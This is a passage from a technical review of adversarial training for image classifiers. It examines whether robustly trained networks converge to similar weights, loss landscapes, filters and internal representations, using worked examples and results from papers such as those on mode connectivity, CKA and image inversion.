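| (0.95, 0.05) | 0 | 0.226 | 0.250 |
| (0.05, 0.95) | 0 | 0.226 | 0.250 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adversarial training can thus have one solution or infinitely many on the same data, depending on how the budget measures a change. The L-infinity tie requires exact copies. If the second input is always 0.9 times the first, the only minimum is (1, 0), because the stronger input gives the same output with less total weight. With inputs that are nearly copies, like neighbouring pixels, other weights would have almost the same loss as the minimum, and a run might stop at one of them.

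A large budget also makes solutions alike, but by making them ignore the input. With an L2 budget of 2, the worst-case loss is 2 at weights (0.5, 0.5) but only 1 at (0, 0), so every successful run ends with zero weights and outputs 0 for every input. Similarity between adversarially trained models therefore means little unless they are also accurate.

### General results for linear models

The two-copy example is a special case of a theorem by Ribeiro and colleagues. The theorem covers linear regression with squared error when there are more weights than training examples and no example is a weighted sum of the others. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly. An exact fit with the smallest norm also minimises the adversarial loss if and only if the budget is at or below a threshold. The norm is L2 for an L2 budget and L1 for an L-infinity budget. Only one exact fit has the smallest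 L2 norm, but several can tie for the smallest L1 norm.

The two training examples in the two-copy problem are mirror images, so the theorem does not cover them together. But they have the same loss, and applying the theorem to one of them gives the thresholds of √2 and 1 found above. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues found, as predicted, that when the budget shrank past the threshold, the adversarially trained model abruptly began to fit its training data exactly.

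Other methods can also make the solution unique. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₂² to the standard loss, has a single solution in the two-copy example. For λ = 0.1, both weights end up at about 0.476 from any start, so the fit is slightly off. Ridge regression approaches the exact fit of smallest norm only as λ goes to zero, while adversarial training reaches it at every budget up to the threshold. Weight decay is the same kind of penalty, so an experiment that compared adversarial training with weight decay to standard training without it could mistake an effect of the penalty for an effect of adversarial training.

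For classification, standard training may favor one solution even without a penalty. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a class from a weighted sum of the inputs. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, the weights grow without limit during training, but their direction converges. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, cite proofs from 2018 that with standard gradient descent this is the max-margin direction, which leaves the largest gap between the boundary and the nearest training example. They prove a similar result for L-infinity adversarial training, where the direction converges to the one that leaves the largest gap after the worst permitted changes to the inputs. Their proof assumes that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under all permitted changes. It covers any constant step size and any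 fixed starting weights, but not random batches or networks with more than one layer.

One of their examples has two inputs from the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a budget of 0.25. A short calculation gives (0.894, 0.447) as the max-margin direction for standard training and (1, 0) for adversarial training. The adversary can reduce the first input's second coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier gains nothing by relying on that coordinate. Both kinds of training have one limiting direction here, so adversarial training changes where the runs converge but does not reduce the number of possible end points.

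Real training runs also stop before they reach the limit. In this example, Feng and Paudice show that the distance from the limiting direction after t steps is roughly ln(ln t)/ln t, which is 0.28 after a thousand steps and 0.19 after a million. They also prove that for any budget and number of steps, there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss stays at least a fixed amount above its lowest possible value. Two runs with the same limit could therefore still differ when training ends.

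### Uniqueness among all possible classifiers

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, drop the restriction to linear models and consider every possible classifier, without asking whether a network could compute it. For two classes, they prove that there is a unique robust classifier under three main conditions:

- each class has a continuous distribution over a connected region of the input space;
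- the adversary pays a strictly convex cost for changing an input, such as (distance/ε)², in place of a hard limit on the size of the change;
- the best attack leaves some inputs that clearly belong to one class.

Here "unique" means that any two such classifiers agree on all inputs except a set of probability zero. This uniqueness result is the closest published one to the claim that the remaining functions are alike, but its second condition excludes the hard budgets of ordinary adversarial training.

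Kim and Kwon also give an example with a hard budget and several solutions. Three equally common classes each sit at a single point in the plane. The adversary can move the first two onto the same short segment but cannot make the third overlap with either. On that segment, a classifier can always choose the first class, always choose the second, or give each a probability of one half, and its worst-case error is one third in all three cases. Because the example also differs from the theorem in having three classes, each a single point, it does not show that the hard budget alone causes the multiple solutions.

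Even where the theorem applies, it gives little reason to expect adversarially trained networks to be more similar than standard ones. Without an adversary, the most accurate classifier is also unique wherever one class is strictly more probable than the other. Standard networks still differ because training does not reach that classifier, and adversarially trained networks can also fall short of the ideal robust classifier in different ways.

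### From linear models to networks

The guarantee of a single direction weakens when the model has several layers. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) studied standard training with infinitely small steps in deep homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Once such a network classifies its training data perfectly, training increases a margin whose definition depends on the algorithm. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equivalent of zero slope for a problem with constraints.

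*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that a KKT point need not be the best solution. It also describes non-homogeneous networks, including ResNets, as poorly understood. A problem can have many KKT points, so different random starts could lead to different ones. These results are about standard training, but they show how much a proof for linear models leaves out. Uniqueness in linear models comes from a loss that is convex in the weights, and the loss of a multilayer network is not.

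Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved a result about adversarial training itself in a two-layer ReLU network. They assumed that each input is a noisy combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, and that the label is the sign of a weighted sum of those patterns' strengths. All the output weights stay fixed at 1. Each hidden unit starts with random weights that happen to favour certain patterns slightly, and training amplifies the advantage. Many units end up with weights of roughly this form:

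$$w_i\approx M_j+\text{a small multiple of}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}.$$

M_j is the pattern that unit i has learned, and w*_{j'} is the weight of pattern j' in the label. The sum is a dense mixture, meaning it contains a little of every other pattern. Ordinary inputs contain only a few patterns, so the mixture hardly affects the output, but an adversary can change the output by adding a small amount of every pattern at once. In this setting, standard training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy. Adversarial training then removes most of the effect of the mixtures and brings robust accuracy close to 100%.

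The random start determines which unit learns which pattern, but not the direction of the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li use this shared direction to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. So in their model, adversarial training removes a component that all standard networks share. The part that remains still depends on the random start, at least in the order of the units.

Their theorem also limits how much closer adversarial training can bring two networks. The training starts from a network trained the standard way and changes its hidden weights by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as the inputs get larger. Suppose two standard networks have hidden weight vectors of length 1 at right angles, about 1.41 apart. If adversarial training moves each vector by 0.1, they are still at least 1.21 apart. The same argument holds after permutation alignment, because reordering does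 not change how far each vector moves. In this model, two adversarially trained networks are therefore almost as far apart after alignment as the standard networks they came from.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where most units kept nearly the same direction during adversarial training. But the theorem does not cover adversarial training from random weights, which is how it is usually done. Allen-Zhu and Li expect such runs to avoid the dense mixtures from the beginning, but say that a direct comparison is hard because even two-layer networks have many equivalent forms that are poorly understood.

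### Different weights for the same function

Even if the first three premises hold and every run of adversarial training learns the same function, the weights can still differ. In the two-copy example with an L2 budget, the best function is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and a one-layer model can compute it with only one pair of weights. A linear network with one hidden unit can compute it with infinitely many sets of weights, but these differ only by rescaling, which a comparison can correct for.

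Networks with two hidden units can also compute the same function with weights that reordering and rescaling the units cannot match. In network A, the first unit has incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and outgoing weight 1, and all the second unit's weights are 0. In network B, both units have incoming weights (0.354, 0.354) and outgoing weight 0.707. Each unit of B contributes half of the output, since 0.707 × 0.354 is 0.25, so B computes the same function as A. Reordering B's units changes nothing because they are identical, and rescaling cannot make the weights match because A uses one unit and B uses two. The cosine similarity between the two networks' weights is 0.71.

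Weight decay does not favour either network, because the squared weights sum to 1.5 in both. The adversarial loss does not favour either one, because it depends only on a network's outputs for the original and altered images, which are identical for any two networks that compute the same function. ReLU units can also be divided in this way, and the wide networks that researchers use have plenty of spare units. If adversarial training does bring weights closer together, it must be partly because of the path that training takes through the equivalent solutions, which depends on the random start and the order of the data.

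Adversarial training may also flatten the loss, which could lower the loss barrier between two networks without bringing their weights closer. Feng and Paudice tracked the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature in any direction, in networks trained on the full dataset at every step. In standard training, sharpness rises and then hovers around 2 divided by the step size. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then fell well below that level, across several architectures, datasets and attacks. They held the worst-case images fixed when measuring sharpness, so their measurements don't account for how those images change with the weights.

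## Evidence from the weights of adversarially trained networks

A brief search found no study that compares robust and standard networks by how similar their aligned weights are across random starts, or by the loss barriers on straight lines between networks of the same kind. The published evidence is less direct and comes from curved paths between robust networks, averages of their weights, and statistics of their filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image.

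### Curves between robust networks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and joined them in pairs: two standard networks, two robust ones, or one of each. Every path was a quadratic Bézier curve,

$$r(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,c+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the fixed weights of the two networks and c is a third set of weights that bends the curve. To find c, they repeatedly picked a random t, computed the loss of the network at that point, and adjusted c to reduce it. They then attacked nine networks along each finished curve with ten steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

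In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained the curves on the standard loss. The loss on clean images had no barrier for any of the three kinds of pair (two standard networks, two robust networks, or one of each). The robust loss, meaning the loss on adversarial images, formed a hill in every case. Networks midway between two robust ones were about as good on clean images as the two they connected, but easier to attack. The hill was less pronounced between two standard networks, perhaps because their robust loss is already high at both ends of the curve. On CIFAR-100, the pattern was the same for two standard networks and for mixed pairs. Zhao and colleagues left out pairs of robust networks because adversarial training worked less well on that dataset.

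Clean and robust loss can separate in this way because the clean loss depends only on the network's outputs for the images themselves, while the robust loss also depends on its outputs for nearby images. Zhao and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves as the pixels change, and this curvature rose and fell along the path together with the robust loss. They also offer a proof of the link, but it is weaker evidence than the measured correlation because one step is doubtful. They assume that the clean loss is constant along the path and then differentiate that equation with respect to the image. This is valid only if the loss is also constant along the path for all nearby images, in which case neither the curvature nor the robust loss could vary along it.

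These curves were trained without any penalty for poor robustness, so a barrier in robust loss along them is weak evidence of how far apart two robust networks are. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues trained the curves adversarially instead, choosing c to minimise the worst-case loss at random points on the path. The barrier then disappeared between two robust networks and between two standard networks, but remained between a robust network and a standard one.

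Under the usual definition, which subtracts the average loss of the two ends from the highest loss on the path, a mixed pair will almost always have a barrier. If the robust loss is 4 at the standard end and 1.5 at the robust end, the average is 2.75. The path includes the standard end, so the barrier is at least 1.25 even if the loss falls steadily along the path. Two standard networks are less likely to have a barrier, because both ends have a high robust loss and a curve trained to be robust can easily stay below it. So the appendix result shows that adversarially trained curves can connect robust networks, but not that robust networks are easier to connect than standard ones.

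Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, connected two robust networks that had different random starts and were trained against different attacks, one with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and the other with an L2 budget of 1. A curve trained on clean images for 50 passes through the data had low robust accuracy against both attacks, but a curve trained on both kinds of adversarial image had high robust accuracy against both. Networks trained to resist different attacks can therefore be joined by a curve with high robust accuracy, so finding such a curve is only weak evidence that two networks have similar weights.

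### What alignment does for robust pairs

Zhao and colleagues joined their networks without matching the order of the units. Tatro and colleagues tested whether the mismatched order caused the barrier. They trained robust networks on CIFAR-100 in three architectures: TinyTen (a narrow ten-layer network with 90,000 parameters), ResNet32 (470,000) and GoogLeNet (about 10 million). They connected each pair of networks by a curve, both with and without aligning the units first, and trained all the curves adversarially.

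Without alignment, both clean and robust accuracy dipped along the curve. Alignment removed or greatly reduced the dip in clean accuracy and made the dip in robust accuracy much smaller. Tatro and colleagues conclude that most of the barrier between robust networks arises because their units are in different orders.

The barriers that Tatro and colleagues found on unaligned curves conflict with an appendix result from Zhao and colleagues, who found no barrier between robust networks once they trained the curve adversarially. The two studies used different architectures, which might explain the conflict. The dataset is a less obvious explanation, because both studies connected robust networks on CIFAR-10. Network size could also play a part, since Tatro and colleagues found that alignment helped their small standard networks most. But their robust GoogLeNet pair, which was far from small,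 also had a barrier before alignment, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Alignment also helps standard networks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of standard CIFAR-100 networks in the same three architectures, at the ends and the worst point of each curve.

| Architecture | Average at the two ends | Worst point, unaligned | Worst point, aligned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TinyTen | 58.1 | 53.2 | 57.7 |
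| ResNet32 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 66.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 73.2 | 69.8 | 72.9 |

For TinyTen, alignment shrinks the dip from 4.9 points to 0.4, and the dip shrinks similarly for the other two architectures. The success of alignment with robust networks therefore shows only that they, like standard networks, have units that an algorithm can usefully match across runs, not that they are unusually alike.

The network at the midpoint of the aligned curve between two robust ResNet32 networks had 5.3 points more clean accuracy and 1.3 points more robust accuracy than the networks at the ends. The midpoint for TinyTen also improved on both measures. The GoogLeNet results were harder to interpret because the curves overfitted. With more training, they kept improving on the training images but became less robust on new ones, so Tatro and colleagues stopped training them after about 20 passes through the data.

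### Why a trained curve is weaker evidence than a straight line

Setting t to one half in the Bézier formula gives the network at the middle of the curve:

$$r(\tfrac12)=\tfrac14\theta_1+\tfrac12 c+\tfrac14\theta_2.$$

Half of the curve's midpoint comes from c, which has as many adjustable numbers as a complete network and which Tatro and colleagues trained on the same data as the endpoints. The 5.3-point gain might come from this extra training and the averaging, rather than from any special closeness between the two robust networks. The midpoint of a straight line is half of θ₁ plus half of θ₂, with no further training to correct it if it performs badly.

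A curve can also avoid a barrier between very different weights, as the earlier example with a spare third unit showed. Curves found in practice seem to do this. Tatro and colleagues compared the activations of networks along their curves and found that the trained midpoint's units mostly matched those of the ends in order, even when they had not aligned the two ends. Training the curve apparently did part of the alignment.

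Moving one network's weights in a straight line towards another's can reveal relations between the two that distance alone misses. Kiss and colleagues' very wide standard networks gained accuracy when moved a tenth of the way towards an aligned partner. Moving them towards the same partner without alignment lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points on average. Kiss and colleagues also built a decoy by giving each of the partner's weights a 50% chance of being replaced with its mirror image on the other side of the first network's value. For example, if the first network has a weight of 0.3 and its partner 0.5, the mirror image is 0.1. Every weight in the decoy is exactly as far from the first network's value as the real partner's weight is, yet moving towards the decoy lowered accuracy by 0.08 points.

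### Averaging the weights of robust networks

Engineers sometimes average the weights of several networks to get one better network, called a model soup. An equal mixture of two networks is the midpoint of the straight line between them. Soups of robust networks seem to offer only limited amounts of the missing straight-line evidence, because most of the successful ones start from a single trained network.

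Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 to resist one kind of attack, such as L-infinity changes. They then trained a copy for ten more passes through the data against another kind, such as L1 changes, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes. As they moved the weights in a straight line from the original to the copy, robustness shifted gradually from the first attack to the second. For the more similar pairs of attacks, some networks along the line were more robust than either endpoint. The method also worked on ImageNet with a vision transformer, which they retrained for between a third of a pass and three passes.

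These networks are linearly connected even though they resist different adversaries, but they share a random initialization and most of their training. Croce and colleagues point out that averaging two networks requires their weights to correspond, and that weights correspond when the networks have a common ancestor. Earlier work had already made soups, or weight averages, from standard networks with a common ancestor. Shared ancestry is therefore a more plausible explanation for the low barriers than adversarial training, and these results don't show whether robust networks trained from separate initializations are also linearly connected.

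There is one relevant report of averaging failing for networks without a common ancestor. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) reports that averaging the weights of a standard network and a robust one does not work when the two are trained independently. These networks differ in training method as well as random start, so the failure doesn't show whether two robust networks would average any better. *Adapters Mixup* (2024), a paper on text classifiers, likewise predicts poor results from averaging substantially different weights, so it averages only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a shared network.

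Rebuffi and colleagues also used adapters, and their results are a reason to be cautious about any overall score of weight similarity. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on clean and adversarial ImageNet images together. It used the same weights for both kinds of image, except for the classification token, a list of 768 adjustable numbers processed alongside the image. With the token for clean images, it classified 83.56% of clean images correctly. With the token for adversarial images, its robust accuracy was 49.87% under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, close to that of a network trained only on adversarial images.

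The two modes differ in about one weight in 112,000, so the cosine similarity between them is probably very close to 1. But when Rebuffi and colleagues let the two kinds of image share every weight, the network kept no robustness. Two networks could therefore have nearly identical weights overall and still differ in the few that determine how they respond to an attack.

### Flatness of the robust loss

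Even a proper straight-line test on robust networks would need care, because a barrier depends on the shape of the loss around the two networks as well as on the distance between them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured this shape for networks that they had trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. Their average-case measure adds a random change ν to the weights and records how much the robust loss rises:

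$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\nu,x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

They limit the change in each layer to a fraction ξ of the length of that layer's weights, and compute fresh adversarial images after each change. A low value means a flat loss.

The relative limit on ν matters because absolute measures of curvature depend on the scale of the weights. For one network, the largest curvature of the loss was 1,990. It fell to 505 when Stutz and colleagues scaled the weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down, though the network's robustness stayed the same. Both changes are close to the factor of four expected from doubling or halving the weights. A comparison of raw curvature between robust and standard networks could therefore mostly reflect the size of their weights.

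Stutz and colleagues found that, across many variants of adversarial training, networks with a flatter robust loss tended to be more robust on test images. Within a single run, the loss around the weights became steeper when training continued long enough to overfit. The barrier between two robust networks could therefore depend on when each run stopped and which variant it used, even if the distance between their weights hardly changed. The study compared adversarially trained networks with one another, so its results don't establish that robust networks are flatter than standard ones.

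The flat region might also be too small to reach from one network to another. Stutz and colleagues tested weight changes of up to half a layer's length (ξ = 0.5). If two weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their midpoint is 0.71 of that length from each, well outside this range. The midpoint is within 0.5 only if the cosine similarity is at least 0.5. In the worst directions, the robust loss rose quickly after changes of only 0.5% of a layer's length, so an average over random directions may be a poor guide to the loss along the line towards another trained network.

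### Filters that remove small changes

The best evidence that robust networks share actual weights comes from their first layer. In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of a robust network for handwritten digits had reduced to a few thresholding filters. Each of these filters scales every pixel, and the ReLU after it sets any pixel below a certain brightness to zero.

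Suppose black is 0, white is 1, and the adversary can change each pixel by up to 0.3. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 0.4) outputs 0 for a black pixel, even if the adversary raises it to 0.3. White pixels require a second unit, ReLU(x − 0.6). Subtracting its output from the first unit's output gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for a white pixel at 1, and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for a white pixel that the adversary has darkened to 0.7. Two thresholds are therefore enough to remove every permitted change to a purely black-and-white image. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so a network loses little by ignoring intermediate shades.

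Colour photographs are harder, because their pixels can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a filter takes a weighted average of a pixel's three colour values, and the unit subtracts 0.5 before the ReLU. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, the adversary can't make the unit respond to a pixel whose average is below about 0.47. But the full change passes through when the average is 0.7, so the filter protects only the darker regions of a photograph.

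Robust networks trained on photographs seem to learn such filters as well. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 71 robust networks, spanning 13 architectures, that other researchers had published for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet1k. For comparison, Gavrikov and Keuper trained a standard network of each architecture, or used an existing one for ImageNet1k. The robust networks contained about 616 million 3 × 3 filters in total.

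In the first layer, standard networks had a varied set of filters, while almost all the robust networks had many filters that mix the colours of a single pixel and ignore its neighbours. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, together with the ReLU, act as thresholds. To test this, they ran a clean image and its adversarial version through randomly selected filters of this type in one robust network and compared the outputs. The adversarial changes disappeared from some regions, such as the cat or the background. This supports their explanation, but it is a visual check on a single network. The first-layer finding also covers only the two CIFAR datasets, because Gavrikov and Keuper left out the larger first-layer filters of the ImageNet1k networks.

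Networks from many research groups, with different architectures and variants of adversarial training, learned the same kind of filter, which suggests a real tendency. But standard networks also have recurring first-layer filters, such as detectors for edges and patches of colour, so adversarial training might replace one common set with another without making the first layers of two networks any more alike. Gavrikov and Keuper had only one standard network per architecture, so they could not measure how much standard first layers vary between random starts.

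### Differences beyond the first layer

To compare the other layers, Gavrikov and Keuper treated each filter as a list of nine numbers. They discarded filters whose weights were all negligible, scaled the rest to the same maximum, and used principal component analysis to find nine basic patterns whose weighted sums reproduce every filter. The patterns were nearly the same in robust and standard networks, but their proportions differed. One pattern accounted for 67% of the variation between filters in standard networks, while the variation was spread more evenly across the patterns in robust networks.

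They then measured how far the proportions in robust networks diverged from those in standard ones, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. The divergence was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and only 0.01 for ImageNet1k. Yet ImageNet1k is the dataset on which Klabunde and colleagues found the clearest growth in the similarity of representations. The two results are compatible, because the first compares robust networks with standard ones and the second compares robust networks with each other. But they suggest that filter statistics are a poor guide to whether networks converge.

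Gavrikov and Keuper doubt that robust and standard filters are as similar on ImageNet1k as they appear. The networks for that dataset were smaller, with an average of 2 million filters compared with about 9 million for the CIFAR datasets, and less robust than those for CIFAR-10.

The robust and standard networks in this comparison were also not equally accurate. The robust networks averaged 86.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.2% for the standard ones. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 62.2% and 72.7%, and on ImageNet1k 60.7% and 78.5%. Some of the robust CIFAR networks were also trained on more data than their standard counterparts. Part of the difference in filters might therefore come from the extra data or the lower accuracy.

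### Are robust weights sparser?

Published findings on the weights of robust networks seem to conflict. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues inspected used only a few of its first-layer filters. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (Wei, Zhao and Li, 2023) cites an earlier study that found sparse, low-rank weights after adversarial training. Sparse weights are mostly zeros, and a low-rank layer combines its inputs in only a few independent ways. By contrast, Gavrikov and Keuper found that robust networks had fewer near-zero filters than standard ones, and that their filters were more varied and overlapped less.

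In their own experiment, Wei and colleagues used a different statistic, the average weight in each filter. In the second convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, three networks from different robust training methods had similar distributions of these averages, each with a sharp peak. The distribution for a standard network was much smoother. The same difference appeared in the first two convolutional layers of three other architectures.

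The choice of layers might explain some of the apparent difference between Wei and colleagues' result and Gavrikov and Keuper's, but the choice of dataset can't, because both studies used CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues looked only at early layers, while Gavrikov and Keuper looked at all of them and noted exceptions to the overall pattern in the first layers and, on CIFAR-10, the deepest ones. The choice of layers could also account for the contrast with the digit network, where the unused filters were in the first layer and the images were far simpler.

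The biggest difference is in the measures. Gavrikov and Keuper call a filter sparse if none of its weights exceeds one-hundredth of the largest weight in its layer. The table applies three measures to three filters from an imaginary layer whose largest weight is 1.

| 3 × 3 filter | Average weight | Sparse by the one-hundredth rule | Weights equal to zero |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| −1, 0, 1 in every row | 0 | No | 3 of 9 |
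| 1 in the centre, 0 elsewhere | 0.11 | No | 8 of 9 |
| 0.005 everywhere | 0.005 | Yes | 0 of 9 |

The first filter detects vertical edges and the third does almost nothing, but their averages are nearly the same. A layer full of strong edge detectors would have a sharp peak of averages at zero and no sparse filters. The second filter, a thresholding filter, has mostly zero weights but doesn't count as sparse because the one-hundredth rule considers whole filters. If all the weights in a layer shrink to a tenth of their size, the averages cluster ten times more tightly, but the share of sparse filters stays the same.

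So robust networks could simultaneously have sharply peaked averages, many individual weights near zero and few near-zero filters. The difference in measures is enough to reconcile the two findings, but only a study that applied all the measures to the same networks could confirm that this is the reason.

Low rank is harder to reconcile with filters that overlap less, but a layer can have both. Gavrikov and Keuper score overlap from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean less overlap and 1 means that all the groups of filters feeding different units are at right angles. If 512 such groups pointed in random directions within the same 64-dimensional subspace, the layer would have low rank but still score about 0.9.

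It is also unclear which of these properties would make two robust networks more alike. If adversarial training leaves fewer filters idle, a network has less spare capacity to compute the same function in different ways, which might favour similar weights. But more working filters would then have to match. Varied filters within each network also don't show that two networks have similar weights, because layers of random weights have the most varied filters.

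### The same filters in different places

These measures don't record which channels each filter connects. A layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 4,096 filters, one for each input-output pair. Shuffling these filters at random would leave all the measures unchanged. Permutation alignment generally can't undo such a shuffle, because reordering units moves whole rows or columns of the 64 × 64 grid of filters at once. Two robust networks could therefore have identical filter statistics in every layer and still have weights that are far apart after the best possible alignment.

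Wei and colleagues' theory for their distributions has a similar limit. They show that, to a first approximation, adversarial training adds a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the pixels. From this they calculate how far the average weight should differ between a robust network and a standard one, assuming both start from random weights with the same mean and variance. The calculation covers only averages and a single update, so it doesn't predict whether two robust runs give the same weight to the same connection.

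The shuffling problem is much smaller in the first layer, because its inputs are the three colour channels, whose order is fixed. If most first-layer filters in two robust networks are thresholding filters, alignment could match most of them, and those weights might be similar. But the first layer holds only 432 of the roughly 46 million weights in WideResNet-34-10, the network in which Gavrikov and Keuper checked the thresholds, so even a perfect match would hardly change the cosine similarity of the full weight vectors.

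## Similarity of internal representations

Most researchers who study the similarity of robust networks compare representations instead of weights. A representation similarity score does not depend on the order of a layer's units, and it can be used across architectures. Researchers usually compare the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. On ordinary photographs, robust networks have more similar representations than standard networks in some experiments but not in others. The difference is more consistent on images that an algorithm has altered to contain only the features one network uses.

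### Four similarity scores

Suppose two networks process the same N images and a researcher records one layer of each. This gives two tables, R and R′, with a row for every image and a column for every unit. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\lVert R'^\top R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^\top R'\rVert_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks, partly to find out whether different random starts lead to similar representations.

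Equivalently, the formula compares two N × N tables, one for each network, that record how similarly the network represents every pair of images. CKA is the cosine similarity between these tables, so a high score means that both networks place mostly the same images close together. If each layer has a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units, and a score of 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82.

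Klabunde and colleagues used three other measures alongside CKA:

- **Orthogonal Procrustes** centres and scales the two tables, rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining distance.
- **Nearest-neighbour (Jaccard) similarity** finds the ten closest images to each image in both networks, then divides the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either. If the lists share five images, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
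- **Representation topology divergence** compares the shapes of the two clouds of points, such as their clusters and loops, and adds up the differences. It has no fixed scale, so it can show a trend but not how similar two networks are in absolute terms.

CKA and Procrustes summarise the whole arrangement of the images, while Jaccard similarity considers only close neighbours.

### Why a high score says little about weights

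All four measures ignore rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and shifts of the whole representation. Ignoring rotations and reflections makes sense because, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains, they preserve every distance and angle between images. They include reordering the units, but also many changes that no reordering can undo.

In a layer with two inputs, two units and no ReLU, network A's units could output x₁ and x₂ while network B's output −x₂ and x₁. B's representation is A's rotated by 90 degrees, so their CKA is 1 on any set of images. But A's weights are (1, 0, 0, 1) and B's are (0, −1, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Swapping B's units gives (1, 0, 0, −1), which still has a cosine similarity of 0 with A's weights.

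Each score also covers only one layer and one set of images. Two networks could compute the same representation at that layer through different earlier layers, or represent animal photographs similarly and other images differently.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA score below 1. For example, rescaling a single ReLU unit leaves the network's function unchanged but stretches the representation in one direction, which usually lowers CKA.

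CKA has other known faults. Klabunde and colleagues cite findings that a few images can dominate the score and that the choice of images can determine the result in early layers. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* that CKA can also fail to detect the deletion of parts of a representation that matter for accuracy.

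### Features that occur together

Two networks can look more alike than they are when they are compared on ordinary photographs. Jones and colleagues identified this problem in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, and a blog post about their work, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (2022), gives an example. Suppose one network has a unit that detects cat ears and another has one that detects cat tails. Most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail, so the two units are active on mostly the same photographs. CKA is then high even though the networks rely on different parts of the animal.

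The remedy that Jones and colleagues propose is image inversion, which builds on the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to isolate robust features. To compare networks A and B:

1. Choose a target photograph and a seed photograph from a different class.
2. Record network A's penultimate activations for both.
3. Compute how changes to the seed's pixels would affect the distance between the two sets of activations, and move the pixels a small step in the direction that reduces it.
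4. Repeat until network A represents the altered seed almost exactly as it represents the target.
5. Do the same for many pairs of photographs, then run all the altered seeds through both networks and compute their similarity.

Klabunde and colleagues write the goal of steps 3 and 4 as

$$\min_s\ \frac{\lVert f(s)-f(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2},$$

where x is the target, s is the altered seed and f gives the activations. The target itself would be a perfect solution, but gradient descent starts from the seed and stops at a solution closer to it. The altered seed gains the features that network A needs for a match, and its other features still come from the seed.

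The table compares two networks this way, one with a single unit that detects ears and one with a single unit that detects furry tails. A value of 1 means the unit is active.

| Target | Seed | Ear unit, target | Tail unit, target | Ear unit, altered seed | Tail unit, altered seed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat | Ship | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | Squirrel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toucan | Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
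| Ship | Toucan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the targets, the two units have identical activations and CKA is 1. On the altered seeds, the ear unit still matches the target, but the tail unit depends on what the seed contained, and CKA is 0.

Klabunde and colleagues inverted a photograph of a fish against a dark background through a robust VGG-16 and a robust DenseNet-161, both trained with an L2 budget of 3. The altered seeds acquired the fish's fins and texture but not the dark background, so both networks seem to rely mainly on the fish. With standard networks of the same two designs, the altered seeds looked almost exactly like the originals.

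### The modified universality hypothesis

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. CKA between pairs of networks averaged 0.67 on ordinary validation photographs but was much lower on images inverted through one network of each pair. Much of the apparent similarity between standard networks therefore came from features that occur together in photographs.

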